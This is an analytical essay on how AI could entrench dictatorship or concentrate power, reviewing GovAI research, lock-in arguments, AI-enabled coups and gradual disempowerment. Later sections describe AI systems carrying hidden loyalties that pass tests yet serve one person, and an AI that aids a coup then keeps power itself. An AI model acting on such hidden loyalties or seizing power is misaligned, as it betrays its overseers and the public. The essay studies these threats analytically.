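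The framework's weakness is that it can cover almost everything. Kilian cited both Krueger and Clarke for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural. Krueger did believe this, but Clarke and Whittlestone had argued that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risks are structural. Even within the small literature on structural risk, people used the term in incompatible ways.

Google DeepMind adopted a similar division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which distinguished misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe was a co-author, as was Emmons, who had asked about the term two years earlier. The paper cited the 2019 Lawfare article and defined structural risks by nearly the same test, as harms involving several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety would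 not have prevented. Its examples included unprecedented surveillance and the lock-in of dictatorships.

They then left structural risks out of the rest of the paper, because such problems often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply, and because each may need its own solution. They expected better alignment methods to help at least a little, by making solutions easier to put into practice. In the case of dictatorship, better alignment methods could help or hurt, because they would also make a ruler's machines more obedient.

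The president with AI police fits none of the four areas well. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, so a government that builds its own police system doesn't misuse it. The system is neither misaligned nor mistaken, because it does what its developer wants. The structural area, in their longer account, covers harms that nobody intends. They say that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything, and that they chose them to group risks with similar technical remedies. One of those remedies is to keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors, which doesn't help when the bad actor owns the system.

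*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists power as one of 13 categories of large-scale risk, based on 86 documents selected from 1,781. The category covers the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of those who control AI. Democracy, fundamental rights, loss of control over AI and irreversible change have separate categories. A lasting dictatorship could fall under all of these categories except loss of control without any AI malfunctioning. Uuk and colleagues recorded what other researchers had written and did not judge how plausible the risks were, so the separate category for power is evidence only that researchers are interested in the risk.

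Other lists place parts of this subject under different headings. An interim version of the taxonomy in *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many earlier lists, puts surveillance and influence at scale under malicious actors and misuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts "power centralization" under social, economic and environmental harms, alongside the unfair distribution of benefits. A reader could conclude that surveillance is a problem of bad actors and concentrated power is a problem of inequality. One comment in the survey connects the two through a hypothetical case, in which three large companies gain power from their data and sell the data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

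The most official list of risks gives concentrated power the least prominence. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which closely resemble misuse, accident and structure. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes systemic risks as broader harms to society from the widespread use of AI. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists them as effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Power concentration is not among the headings. A ruler's use of AI to manipulate people could still count as malicious use, but it would then be in a different category from the changes that made the ruler so strong.

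Recent surveys of catastrophic risk treat the subject separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a section on power concentration that covers companies, which benefit from their data and computing power, and states, which benefit from surveillance and automated government. It opens with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". The section treats corporate and state power as different routes to a similar result, in which individuals have less control over their lives. It also describes concentrated power as nearly impossible to reverse, a much stronger claim that needs an explanation of what would stop people from reversing it.

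*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks for that explanation. Its section on concentrated power includes cases where the technology does what its operators intend, but the paper does not accept concentration alone as proof of a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. In the case of the president, they would have to show that the police can stop one election and that the machines can also defeat the court ruling, the general strike and the split in the ruling party that might bring the election back a year later.

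## What Oxford produced on the subject from 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2021, GovAI listed one new work mainly about how AI could end democracy, a blog essay by Ben Garfinkel. GovAI's researchers wrote much more about things that might contribute to that, including inequality, privacy and government control of technology. So the claim that little research followed is right about dictatorship itself but understates the work on its possible causes.

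### Counting the works

The number of works on this subject depends on how they are classified. A "direct" work is mainly about how AI could help a few people dominate everyone else. A "mechanism" work is mainly about something that could bring this about: unequal wealth, surveillance, repression, persuasion, a government's or company's control of AI, or a central world authority. A "mention" touches on one of these topics but is mainly about something else.

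GovAI's four annual reports for these years contain 94 entries for its own research, essays and other public work. Of these, 14 repeat or summarise another entry, and 13 are talks, interviews, courses, reading lists or a newsletter. That leaves 67 separate written works. Three of them (the agenda, the policy paper and the Lawfare article) first set out the frameworks, so the other 64 could count as follow-up. The table classifies them based on their titles and GovAI's summaries, and lists each under the year it first appeared.

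| Year | Works | Direct | Mechanism | Mention | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2020 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| 2021 | 24 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 64 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 40 |

Of the 17 works on mechanisms, five are about wealth and income, including the Windfall Clause, and four are about who owns or controls AI. Another four are about privacy and surveillance, and three, including *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, are about central control of dangerous technology. The last is a report on public opinion. Nobody at GovAI wrote a work mainly about whether armed machines would free a ruler from depending on soldiers, or about how dictatorships survive.

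Some of these classifications are debatable. A stricter reader might say that a study of companies' patents, or of an international body for AI, has little to do with domination. Leaving out all the works on ownership and central control would reduce the count from 17 to 10. A more generous reader might count the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI as a mechanism rather than a mention, since it covers political threats as well as digital and physical ones. The number of mentions is the least reliable, because a summary of two or three sentences can omit a passing remark. None of this changes the number of direct works much.

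The work on privacy also differed in emphasis from Dafoe's warning. In the 2020 list, GovAI described a paper on "structured transparency", the attempt to let people use sensitive data without enabling its misuse. Its examples were open research, energy management and credit scoring. In another piece, Garfinkel argued that people had gained privacy from their families and neighbours even as they lost it to institutions, and that the gain might offset the loss. But privacy from one's neighbours is little protection against a dictator's police.

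In 2022, the closest addition was Clarke and Whittlestone's clarification of structural risk, which dealt with how to think about risks in general.

### What the lists leave out

Publication lists are a poor record of what a small group thought about or told other people, and no list records what Dafoe and Bostrom said about power at their 2018 engagements. That year, according to GovAI, Dafoe gave several talks a month and spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Bostrom had about 50 media engagements and attended private events run by Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos.

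Dafoe made some of his plainest remarks on the subject in an interview with Wiblin and Harris, which the 2018 research list does not include. He said it would not be very hard to build a system that tracks what people say and do and picks out those who might obstruct a political objective. Wiblin suggested that a major state would only have to be willing to build it. Dafoe agreed, but added that the public, where it has power, would also have to fail to defend itself.

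Other work stayed private. GovAI's 2019 report mentions a number of internal documents by Garfinkel on arguments about AI risk, many of which he shared with the Open Philanthropy Project. A count of published papers leaves out such advice, which may have influenced how a large funder spent its money.

Some work also appears on the lists years after it began. In slides from 2019, Dafoe described a project on the American government's "levers of influence" over AI companies, and the resulting report came out in October 2021. Work that began in 2020 could therefore be missing from all four lists.

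GovAI's events came closer to the subject than most of its papers did. In 2020, it held one webinar on what censorship implies for AI and another on technological change and the future of democratic capitalism. Dafoe was a discussant at both. In 2021, it hosted Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore to discuss digital democracy. These events suggest GovAI was interested in the subject, but the speakers mostly presented research they had done elsewhere.

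The annual reports list affiliates' work separately, and the table excludes those 23 entries. They include a study of AI-generated text as a tool of misinformation and a study of Americans' views on surveillance during the pandemic. GovAI's network thus covered persuasion and surveillance somewhat better than its core team did.

### China's AI strategy

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) gave the most detailed account of a government that might use AI in the way Dafoe feared, though most of the report is about industrial strategy. Ding published it in March 2018, five months before Dafoe's agenda, and thanked Dafoe for comments.

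Ding compared countries on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. He estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver and averaged the four shares. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which Ding measured by number of mobile users. It had 20% of the world's mobile users, and the United States had 5.5%.

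He then estimated that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver for China to draw level. His figures imply a weight of about 5.2. He acknowledged that the index was rough, and its scores are now far out of date. It also measures the wrong thing for a study of repression, because a government can watch its citizens with technology well behind the best in the world.

Ding devoted about a page to what he called social governance. The Chinese government's 2017 plan gave AI an "irreplaceable" role in maintaining social stability, and officials praised AI's value for predictive policing. Shanghai was testing a system that reviewed evidence in criminal cases. The Ministry of Public Security was reportedly building the world's largest facial-recognition database and trying out extensive surveillance in Xinjiang. Ding thought China might provide a model of "robust authoritarianism"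 that other countries would find attractive.

He put that phrase in quotation marks but did not define it. The wording falls between Dafoe's "reinforced authoritarianism" of January and "robust totalitarianism" of August. This suggests that people around GovAI were already discussing the idea in similar terms, though it doesn't show who thought of it first.

Ding's account of Chinese politics may be more useful than his page on surveillance, because it identifies the supporters a ruler must keep happy when he relies on other people's engineers. Ding argued that China's approach to AI was neither monolithic nor directed entirely from above. Ministries, local governments, laboratories and private companies all had their own interests, and the planned social credit system depended on companies' technical expertise. The central government was seeking more influence over large technology companies,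 for instance by establishing party committees inside them.

### What the public thought

Dafoe said that an AI dictatorship would depend partly on the public failing to defend itself, which makes public opinion about AI relevant. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans with the polling company YouGov and published the results in 2019. They asked about automation at work, international cooperation, the importance of various AI governance problems, and how much people trusted different organisations to develop and regulate AI.

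In a separate report for the Brookings Institution, Zhang concluded that an overwhelming majority of Americans wanted AI to be carefully managed but disagreed on how to regulate particular uses. Her three cases were facial recognition by the police, social media algorithms, and lethal autonomous weapons. They correspond closely to the surveillance, persuasion and repression in Dafoe's agenda.

General support for careful management gives little protection if people disagree about each specific measure, because a government that wants police cameras only needs to persuade people about cameras. The survey also covered a single democracy, when few respondents had any experience of such systems. Researchers would need repeated surveys, preferably in countries losing their democratic institutions, to learn whether people notice the danger in time.

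Zhang, Dafoe and four colleagues later surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and compared their answers with the public's. Researchers like these might have to decide whether to build AI systems for a ruler, so their views could matter more than an average voter's.

### Garfinkel's case against lasting democracy

In his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Garfinkel asked how surprised people should be if democracy is no more common in a thousand years than it was in the year 1000. He first looked only at the historical record. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Other trends, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe, lasted about as long as modern democracy has and then reversed. But Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer.

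He then turned to the political economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of democracy's rise. They argue that elites resist democracy because it means giving up power and accepting policies that ordinary people want. Elites resist less if those policies would do them little harm, or if refusing might cause a revolt.

Industrialisation changed both calculations. Poor farmers have good reason to demand a share of a landowner's estate, which is easy to divide, but a car factory is hard to divide without reducing its output, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial owners also benefit from some of what voters want, such as schools that train their future workers. Meanwhile, workers in cities can gather quickly, mass armies give ordinary people weapons and training, and unrest can disrupt long supply chains.

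Complete automation could undo these changes. Strikes would lose their force, and machines might suppress protests. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, so the poor would have more reason to demand radical redistribution. The rich would no longer gain anything from educating the poor.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the elite has 100 units of wealth and would lose all of it in a successful revolt.

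| Economy | Elite's loss under democracy | Chance of a successful revolt if it refuses | Expected loss if it refuses | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 60 | 20% | 20 | Refuse |
| Industrial | 20 | 40% | 40 | Accept democracy |
| Automated | 70 | 1% | 1 | Refuse |

Garfinkel described the present as a period between industrialisation and widespread automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. He gave about a 4-in-5 chance that, in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today, assuming people and states still exist, but he warned readers not to take the number too seriously.

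One commenter thought the estimate should stay nearer to 50% until somebody had checked how often trends that last two centuries go on to last much longer. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of such trends, but pointed out that historians may have failed to record many short-lived ones, especially in older periods, so the database could make trends look more durable than they were.

A harder problem for Garfinkel is that Acemoglu and Robinson's account, as he uses it, explains why elites agree to give people the vote but not why they could later take it away. Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, and they could tax the owners of machines or spread ownership widely before automation is complete. Garfinkel's prediction requires that they do neither while their labour still gives them power. This seems quite possible, but the theory doesn't establish it.

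Even this direct work is about whether democracy would decline, not about robust totalitarianism. Garfinkel's prediction would come true in a world of ordinary dictatorships that regularly replaced one another. In the discussion, he wrote that a lack of democracy would not necessarily lead to a dystopia, though he expected the average dictator to have worse values than other people. He also admitted that he had not thought very hard about what dictatorship would mean for the lock-in of values. At Oxford, von Knebel (2026) has since taken up the question of democratic decline in *Tearing at the Seams?*, arguing that modern democracy depends on conditions that may not last.

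### Who controls a strategic technology

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung asked how control over a technology moves between the state, companies and researchers as the technology develops. She described each group by its goals, resources and constraints, and studied where their interests matched or conflicted. She tested this model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States and found that it accurately described much of their history.

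She applied the model to AI and predicted that laws would increasingly constrain companies and that governments would press them to serve national defence. Some companies would sell to the state willingly. Researchers would lose influence, despite recent protests by employees at AI companies, and the state would probably become both motivated and able to control AI's development and spread.

Leung expected the state to use export controls among its tools, as the United States has since done by restricting sales of AI chips to China. She expected this even though she, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer had argued the same year that export controls are a poor tool for technologies like AI unless governments use them carefully.

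Her thesis is relevant to domination because growing state control can protect citizens from powerful companies or give a would-be dictator the means to rule them. Her three cases can't show which is more likely, because they all come from one country that remained a democracy throughout. They show how a state gains control of a technology, but not what happens when its leaders are trying to avoid elections.

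### Openness as a limit on monopoly

Before the agenda, Bostrom examined a related problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which he issued as a technical report in 2016 and published as a journal article in 2017. The paper considers what would happen if AI developers shared more of their code, scientific ideas, safety methods, capabilities and goals.

He thought openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI. But if everyone has the same code and ideas, the leading developers will be closer together, and none can adopt a safety measure that causes delay without falling behind. Openness could therefore make an accident more likely. Dafoe later faced the same conflict in the agenda, between preventing monopoly and preventing accidents.

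As a partial answer, Bostrom favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals, which need not involve releasing its code. This could also make it harder for a company's leaders to secretly prepare to seize power, though he did not develop that use of the idea. The supervisors would need some way to intervene if they found such a plan.

He discussed dictatorship in only part of one sentence, writing that facial recognition and data mining might help oppressive regimes target dissidents, and citing work from 2008. He listed social control among the concerns that policymakers should monitor, but thought favourable effects, such as less crime and terrorism, were perhaps at least as plausible. Overall, he expected faster AI progress to be beneficial in the short and medium term. Citizens of free and unfree countries might reasonably disagree about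 that, because governments decide what counts as a crime and therefore what better crime surveillance is used against.

### A survey without a totalitarian scenario

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% between five scenarios and "other" by how likely they found each one (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

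- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence, and humans end up extinct or permanently powerless.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- AI makes a war between humans so much worse that it ends in an existential catastrophe.
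- One or more people cause a catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, other than in such a war.

The survey had no separate scenario for totalitarian rule. A respondent who feared a permanent AI dictatorship could have put it under misuse or under "other", but the published totals don't show how many did. Such a dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe under the survey's definition, which did not require human extinction. Clarke and his colleagues did refer respondents to Dafoe's agenda, but for the scenario about war.

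Among the respondents, who worked on AI risk, the median probability for each of the five scenarios, including misuse, was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems displace human control, which left 50% for war, misuse and everything else.

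These percentages assume that an AI catastrophe happens. Someone who saw a 10% chance of one and gave misuse 12% would put the chance of catastrophic misuse at 1.2%. Respondents also disagreed far more than these figures show, and each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Clarke and his colleagues concluded that researchers should explore the neglected scenarios in more detail and warned against relying heavily on the figures. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* later described a version of every scenario in the survey that did not involve a takeover by AI.

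*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021), a review for an Oxford University Press handbook, examined the loss of control over AI, an AI arms race and the use of AI in weapons as the main routes to catastrophe. Totalitarian rule was again not among them. The review organised these routes using Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories of accident, structure and misuse. It concentrated mostly on human extinction, as the least controversial kind of existential risk, and this focus makes it easy to overlook a dictatorship whose subjects are still alive.

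### What the university counted as influence

British universities describe the effects of their research in case studies for a national assessment that helps determine their funding. Oxford's case study on AI for the 2021 assessment covers work from 2013 to 2020. It lists influence on the public, policy, AI laboratories and philanthropy.

As evidence of public reach, the university cited translations of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* into 31 languages and about seven million views of his related talk. As evidence of influence on policy, it cited recommendations by parliamentary committees that had heard from the institute's researchers. These included creating a standing commission on AI and having universities require applicants for AI research funding to show that they understood how others might misuse their work. OpenAI had said it would adopt several proposals from a joint report on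 making claims about AI easier to check. The Open Philanthropy Project had committed almost $115 million since 2015 to reducing risks from advanced AI, and its chief executive said Bostrom's book was one reason he took those risks seriously.

The case study does not mention dictatorship, surveillance or concentrated power. Its six references include the superintelligence policy paper but not the agenda, and its account of the research never discusses the paper. It presents the Windfall Clause as a development of an economic idea in Bostrom's book.

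This is good evidence of what the university thought it could document, but much weaker evidence of what its researchers cared about. The assessment rewards effects outside academia, such as a recommendation in a parliamentary report. Dafoe's warning about totalitarianism was aimed largely at other researchers and had few demonstrable effects of that kind by the end of 2020.

### Digital authoritarianism outside Oxford

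Researchers elsewhere also wrote extensively about AI and authoritarian government in these years. Ding relied on some of them, including scholars who called China's approach "Digital Leninism". Feldstein's work on digital repression appeared in 2019. The China Story's *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares* described Sharp Eyes, a programme to cover China's main public places with live cameras, named after a Cultural Revolution saying that encouraged people to inform on each other. In a collection of essays on China, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, noted that the government's AI plan promised better public services and tighter control of unrest in the same paragraph. A reviewer of Jinghan Zeng's *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022) cautioned that many of the applications were still at an early stage. The National Endowment for Democracy's later *Data-Centric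 Authoritarianism* examines how China's technology could spread repression to other countries. These writers mostly studied existing governments and the tools their police already use. They had far more evidence than the Oxford group about how AI helps a regime today, but they seldom asked whether it could make one impossible to remove.

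## How research after 2022 filled in what the early accounts omitted

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) is the fullest attempt to work out whether AI could make a regime impossible to remove. Later researchers asked how a few people would seize power, and whether everyone else could lose their influence even if nobody seized power. Dafoe and Bostrom had mentioned all of these possibilities without working through how they would happen.

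### How a regime could become permanent

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had already written that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He could link only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel's report with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman is dated October 2022, and the research organisation Forethought released a web version a year later.

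Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but doesn't require superintelligence.

The founders of a permanent regime would need a way to pass on exactly what they wanted, and a written constitution is of little help with questions its drafters never considered. With AGI, the founders could store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a person or an AI that had learned their views in detail, and later officials could ask it questions. Keeping the stored mind intact is ordinary engineering. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and among five about once in 100,000. Storing copies on different continents protects against fires and earthquakes.

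The founders would also need officials who keep doing what the stored mind wants. Human officials have their own ambitions, and their views change as they age and learn. Finnveden and colleagues thought a regime could keep AI officials loyal by testing them in simulated crises, having other copies supervise them and regularly resetting them to an earlier state. Before a major decision, the regime could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer.

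Finally, the regime would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assumed that it already dominated the world militarily and economically, and asked whether it could watch everyone closely enough to stay dominant. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having one AI watch one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year, and watching 8 billion people about $700 trillion, several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Two decades at the slowest rate would bring the annual cost down to about $2,400 per person, and one decade at the fastest to about $290, roughly twice what Bostrom estimated for his surveillance necklaces.

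They doubted that a regime would need to go so far. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or escaping into space to found a competitor. It could probably let them say what they liked, because angry citizens can't threaten a government whose essential workers are all loyal machines. A regime that nobody can remove has less need to be totalitarian, and if it controls private life anyway, the reason is more likely to be ideology than security.

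Finnveden and colleagues also went through the reasons past governments have fallen or changed, and considered what would remove each one.

| Source of change | Past example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government or something close to it |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Longer lives, or AI systems that hold power themselves |
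| Technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | One group so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI in place of human supporters |

The argument for permanence in the top row works only if the regime is global or has no serious rivals, because a totalitarian government in one country could automate its army and police and still lose a war. This settles a point that Dafoe left vague by putting "global" in brackets in his 2020 essay. If he meant a regime that lasts forever, the brackets should be removed.

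Dafoe had not discussed succession, which may matter less than it seems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside pointed out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that totalitarian regimes have often been vulnerable when a dictator dies, and that AI systems could give a leadership much more continuity because they are hard to "kill". Caplan had likewise blamed succession for most of the ideological change in communist countries. But Finnveden and colleagues cited an analysis by Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, evidently because most lose power for other reasons first. That average includes many weak dictators, though, and may be a poor guide to the few who had crushed all opposition, for whom death was the main threat left.

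### Objections to permanence

Finnveden and colleagues argued that such a regime is feasible, but mostly did not address whether anyone is likely to build one. Their strongest claim also depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and let it defend itself. It is much easier to believe that a regime could keep total dominance than that it could gain it.

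The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that the machines will stay loyal. Majority votes can correct random errors in individual copies, but a persuasive argument could sway all the copies at once. Finnveden and colleagues saw this problem and answered that a sufficiently cautious regime could forbid its machines to think about dangerous questions and, in the extreme case, stop all progress in philosophy and technology. This would suit a dogmatic government far better than an open-minded one, so if they are right, the regimes least willing to discover their own mistakes would be the best able to last.

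They were confident that a society could store information and hold off rivals, but less confident that it could keep AI aligned with a goal for very long periods. Setting aside the chance of meeting aliens, they thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They were more confident that one could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a regime that accepts stagnation can avoid most sources of change.

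A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk has to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. No human institution has shown stability close to that, so the argument that a totalitarian regime could last that long depends entirely on the claim that AI removes the usual causes of failure.

But a regime wouldn't need such stability from the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that it could first aim to last a few decades, use that time to become more secure, and then repeat the process. If the yearly risk of collapse begins at 1%, as it might for an ordinary government, and halves every 20 years, the chance that the regime never falls is about 75%. If the risk stops declining at any point, the regime will eventually fall. Because the process is gradual, opponents might never clearly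 see that their last chance had come.

The same methods could also protect good institutions. A democracy, for example, could use loyal AI systems to make itself stable against everything except its citizens' votes. Finnveden and colleagues thought some stability might be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent later, so their report covers what to lock in as well as whether to lock anything in.

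Finnveden and colleagues explain why the usual means of correction might fail against a world government with loyal machines. Their explanation applies much less to a president who has only cancelled an election, because that president still has foreign rivals and human supporters.

### How a few people could seize power

Finnveden later worked on the missing step with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argued that a very small group, perhaps a single person, could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. People who plan a coup today need soldiers, officials and technicians to help or at least stand aside, and the paper describes three ways AI could remove that need.

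A head of state or a general could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Dafoe had seen this danger in armed robots, but it also arises when AI replaces the civil servants who run the ministries and the analysts who might notice what was going on.

Someone who builds AI could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests and serves its customers well but acts in one person's interest at a critical moment. The head of a company might do this before selling the system to an army. Because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation of systems to the next and persist long after anyone had reason to look for it.

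The remaining route is exclusive access. If a company develops a system far better than any other at strategy, hacking or weapons design, the few people who control it could use it before anyone outside the company knows it exists. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that would not leak the plan.

Company leaders are much more prominent here than in Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe wrote about publics, elites and leaders, and about how democracies turn into something worse, which suggests he had politicians in mind. He did imagine a leading laboratory close to superhuman abilities, but mainly as an organisation that needed good advice. Bostrom and colleagues had accepted that a company might gain a decisive strategic advantage, but didn't describe what its managers would do on the way. The change matters for prevention because constitutions, which contain many rules to restrain a president,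 have hardly any to restrain a chief executive whose product has become more powerful than the army.

Davidson and colleagues wanted AI developers to set and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, to audit those systems for hidden loyalties, and to share the most capable ones with several parties. They also wanted governments to set principles for their own use of AI, to supervise the leading developers, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

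Buying military robots from several suppliers might reduce the risk of a disloyal force. If each supplier has a 5% chance of having sold robots with a hidden loyalty, an army with one supplier faces a 5% risk. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots and a plotter needs two thirds, at least two suppliers must be compromised. The chance of that is about 0.7%, and even then the robots might be loyal to different people. But the risk could return to 5% if all three suppliers built their robots on the same underlying model. Using several suppliers also doesn't constrain a president who lawfully commands all the robots.

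A plotter who replaces people with AI also removes the people who could have kept the AI under control. If the AI has goals of its own, it may help with the coup and then keep the power for itself. This risk should make a careful plotter hesitate, but a rash one could go ahead and cause an AI takeover that might not otherwise have happened.

In January 2026 Anthropic addressed this danger in a constitution for its AI model Claude, a document about how the model should think and behave. Anthropic wrote that people who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. Claude should therefore refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping anyone gain extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things the constitution says Claude must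 never do.

The rule nearly restores what Dafoe had called the "protection of human decency", with a machine's refusal in place of a person's. It works only if training makes the model follow it, and outsiders can't confirm that by reading the document. The constitution covers general-use Claude models, and Anthropic said that it also has specialised models that don't fully fit it. A plotter inside a company or a government would have good reason to use one of those. Deciding what counts as illegitimate is also hard, especially for a system that sees only one small task at a time. For example, a request to draft an emergency decree may come from a government facing a flood or from one about to abolish parliament.

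### Why the agreements have to come early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, placed "the risk of *human* takeover" alongside AI takeover among the major challenges of advanced AI. They disputed a common view that everything depends on alignment and that, once AI does what its makers want, people can use it to solve all their other problems.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) argued that AI systems doing research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions kept to their usual pace. If the events of the Cold War had happened ten times as fast, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. By the same arithmetic, a court that takes 30 days to rule on an emergency decree would see as much happen in that time as used to happen in 300 days. A leader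 could break the law, benefit from it and become too powerful to punish before the first hearing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore thought people should agree on how to share power before the intelligence explosion begins, for nearly the same reason Bostrom and colleagues had given with their veil of ignorance. MacAskill and Moorhouse were more specific about what to do now. They wanted data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and they wanted many parties to have access to the most advanced AI.

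Sharing access to AI also carries risks. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, that governments might respond with intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted few, and that this "overcorrection" could end in an entrenched totalitarian regime. This gives a plausible reason why a democracy might, with good intentions, build the tools a dictatorship would need, as Bostrom had also feared. Yet they recommended stricter biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, better detection of misuse and legal liability for developers. These measures would mainly control citizens and companies, and none would do much to restrain a government.

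### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, the culture and the state without anyone seizing power. They hand over one task after another to AI because it is cheaper or better. One co-author, David Krueger, had earlier criticized the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse.

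Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, which keeps them roughly in line with human needs even when nobody is steering them. The second influence is easy to overlook because, as the researchers put it, "we have never seen its absence".

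In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make coffee and houses because people have wages to spend on them. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and companies increasingly produce for other companies and their machines. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses customers to faster competitors that don't.

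Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compared such governments with rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of them from taxes on people's wages and spending. A strike that halves people's incomes costs it 40% of its revenue. After automation it collects 300 units, only 5 of them from those taxes, and the same strike costs it less than 1%. The government can then ignore the strikers more easily, and it also needs fewer people as soldiers and clerks.

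The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than they drew from it. Oil wealth has helped many autocrats, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. How a government uses independent income seems to depend a good deal on its existing institutions.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that killed or impoverished its followers tended to die out. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive no matter how much it harms people.

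Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state also regulates what they read and watch to protect them from manipulative AI, it gains power over their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues called this shifting the burden, and accepted that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the whole process.

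The newer scenario resembles the agenda's value erosion because competition drives both. Under value erosion, a company owner might want to treat staff well but give up that value, while staying in charge, because rivals who don't share it are winning. In the newer scenario, the owner lets AI choose suppliers, then investments, then strategy, and ends up signing decisions that nobody at the company understands. Each step may feel like an improvement, so there may be no painful choice to alert anyone to the problem.

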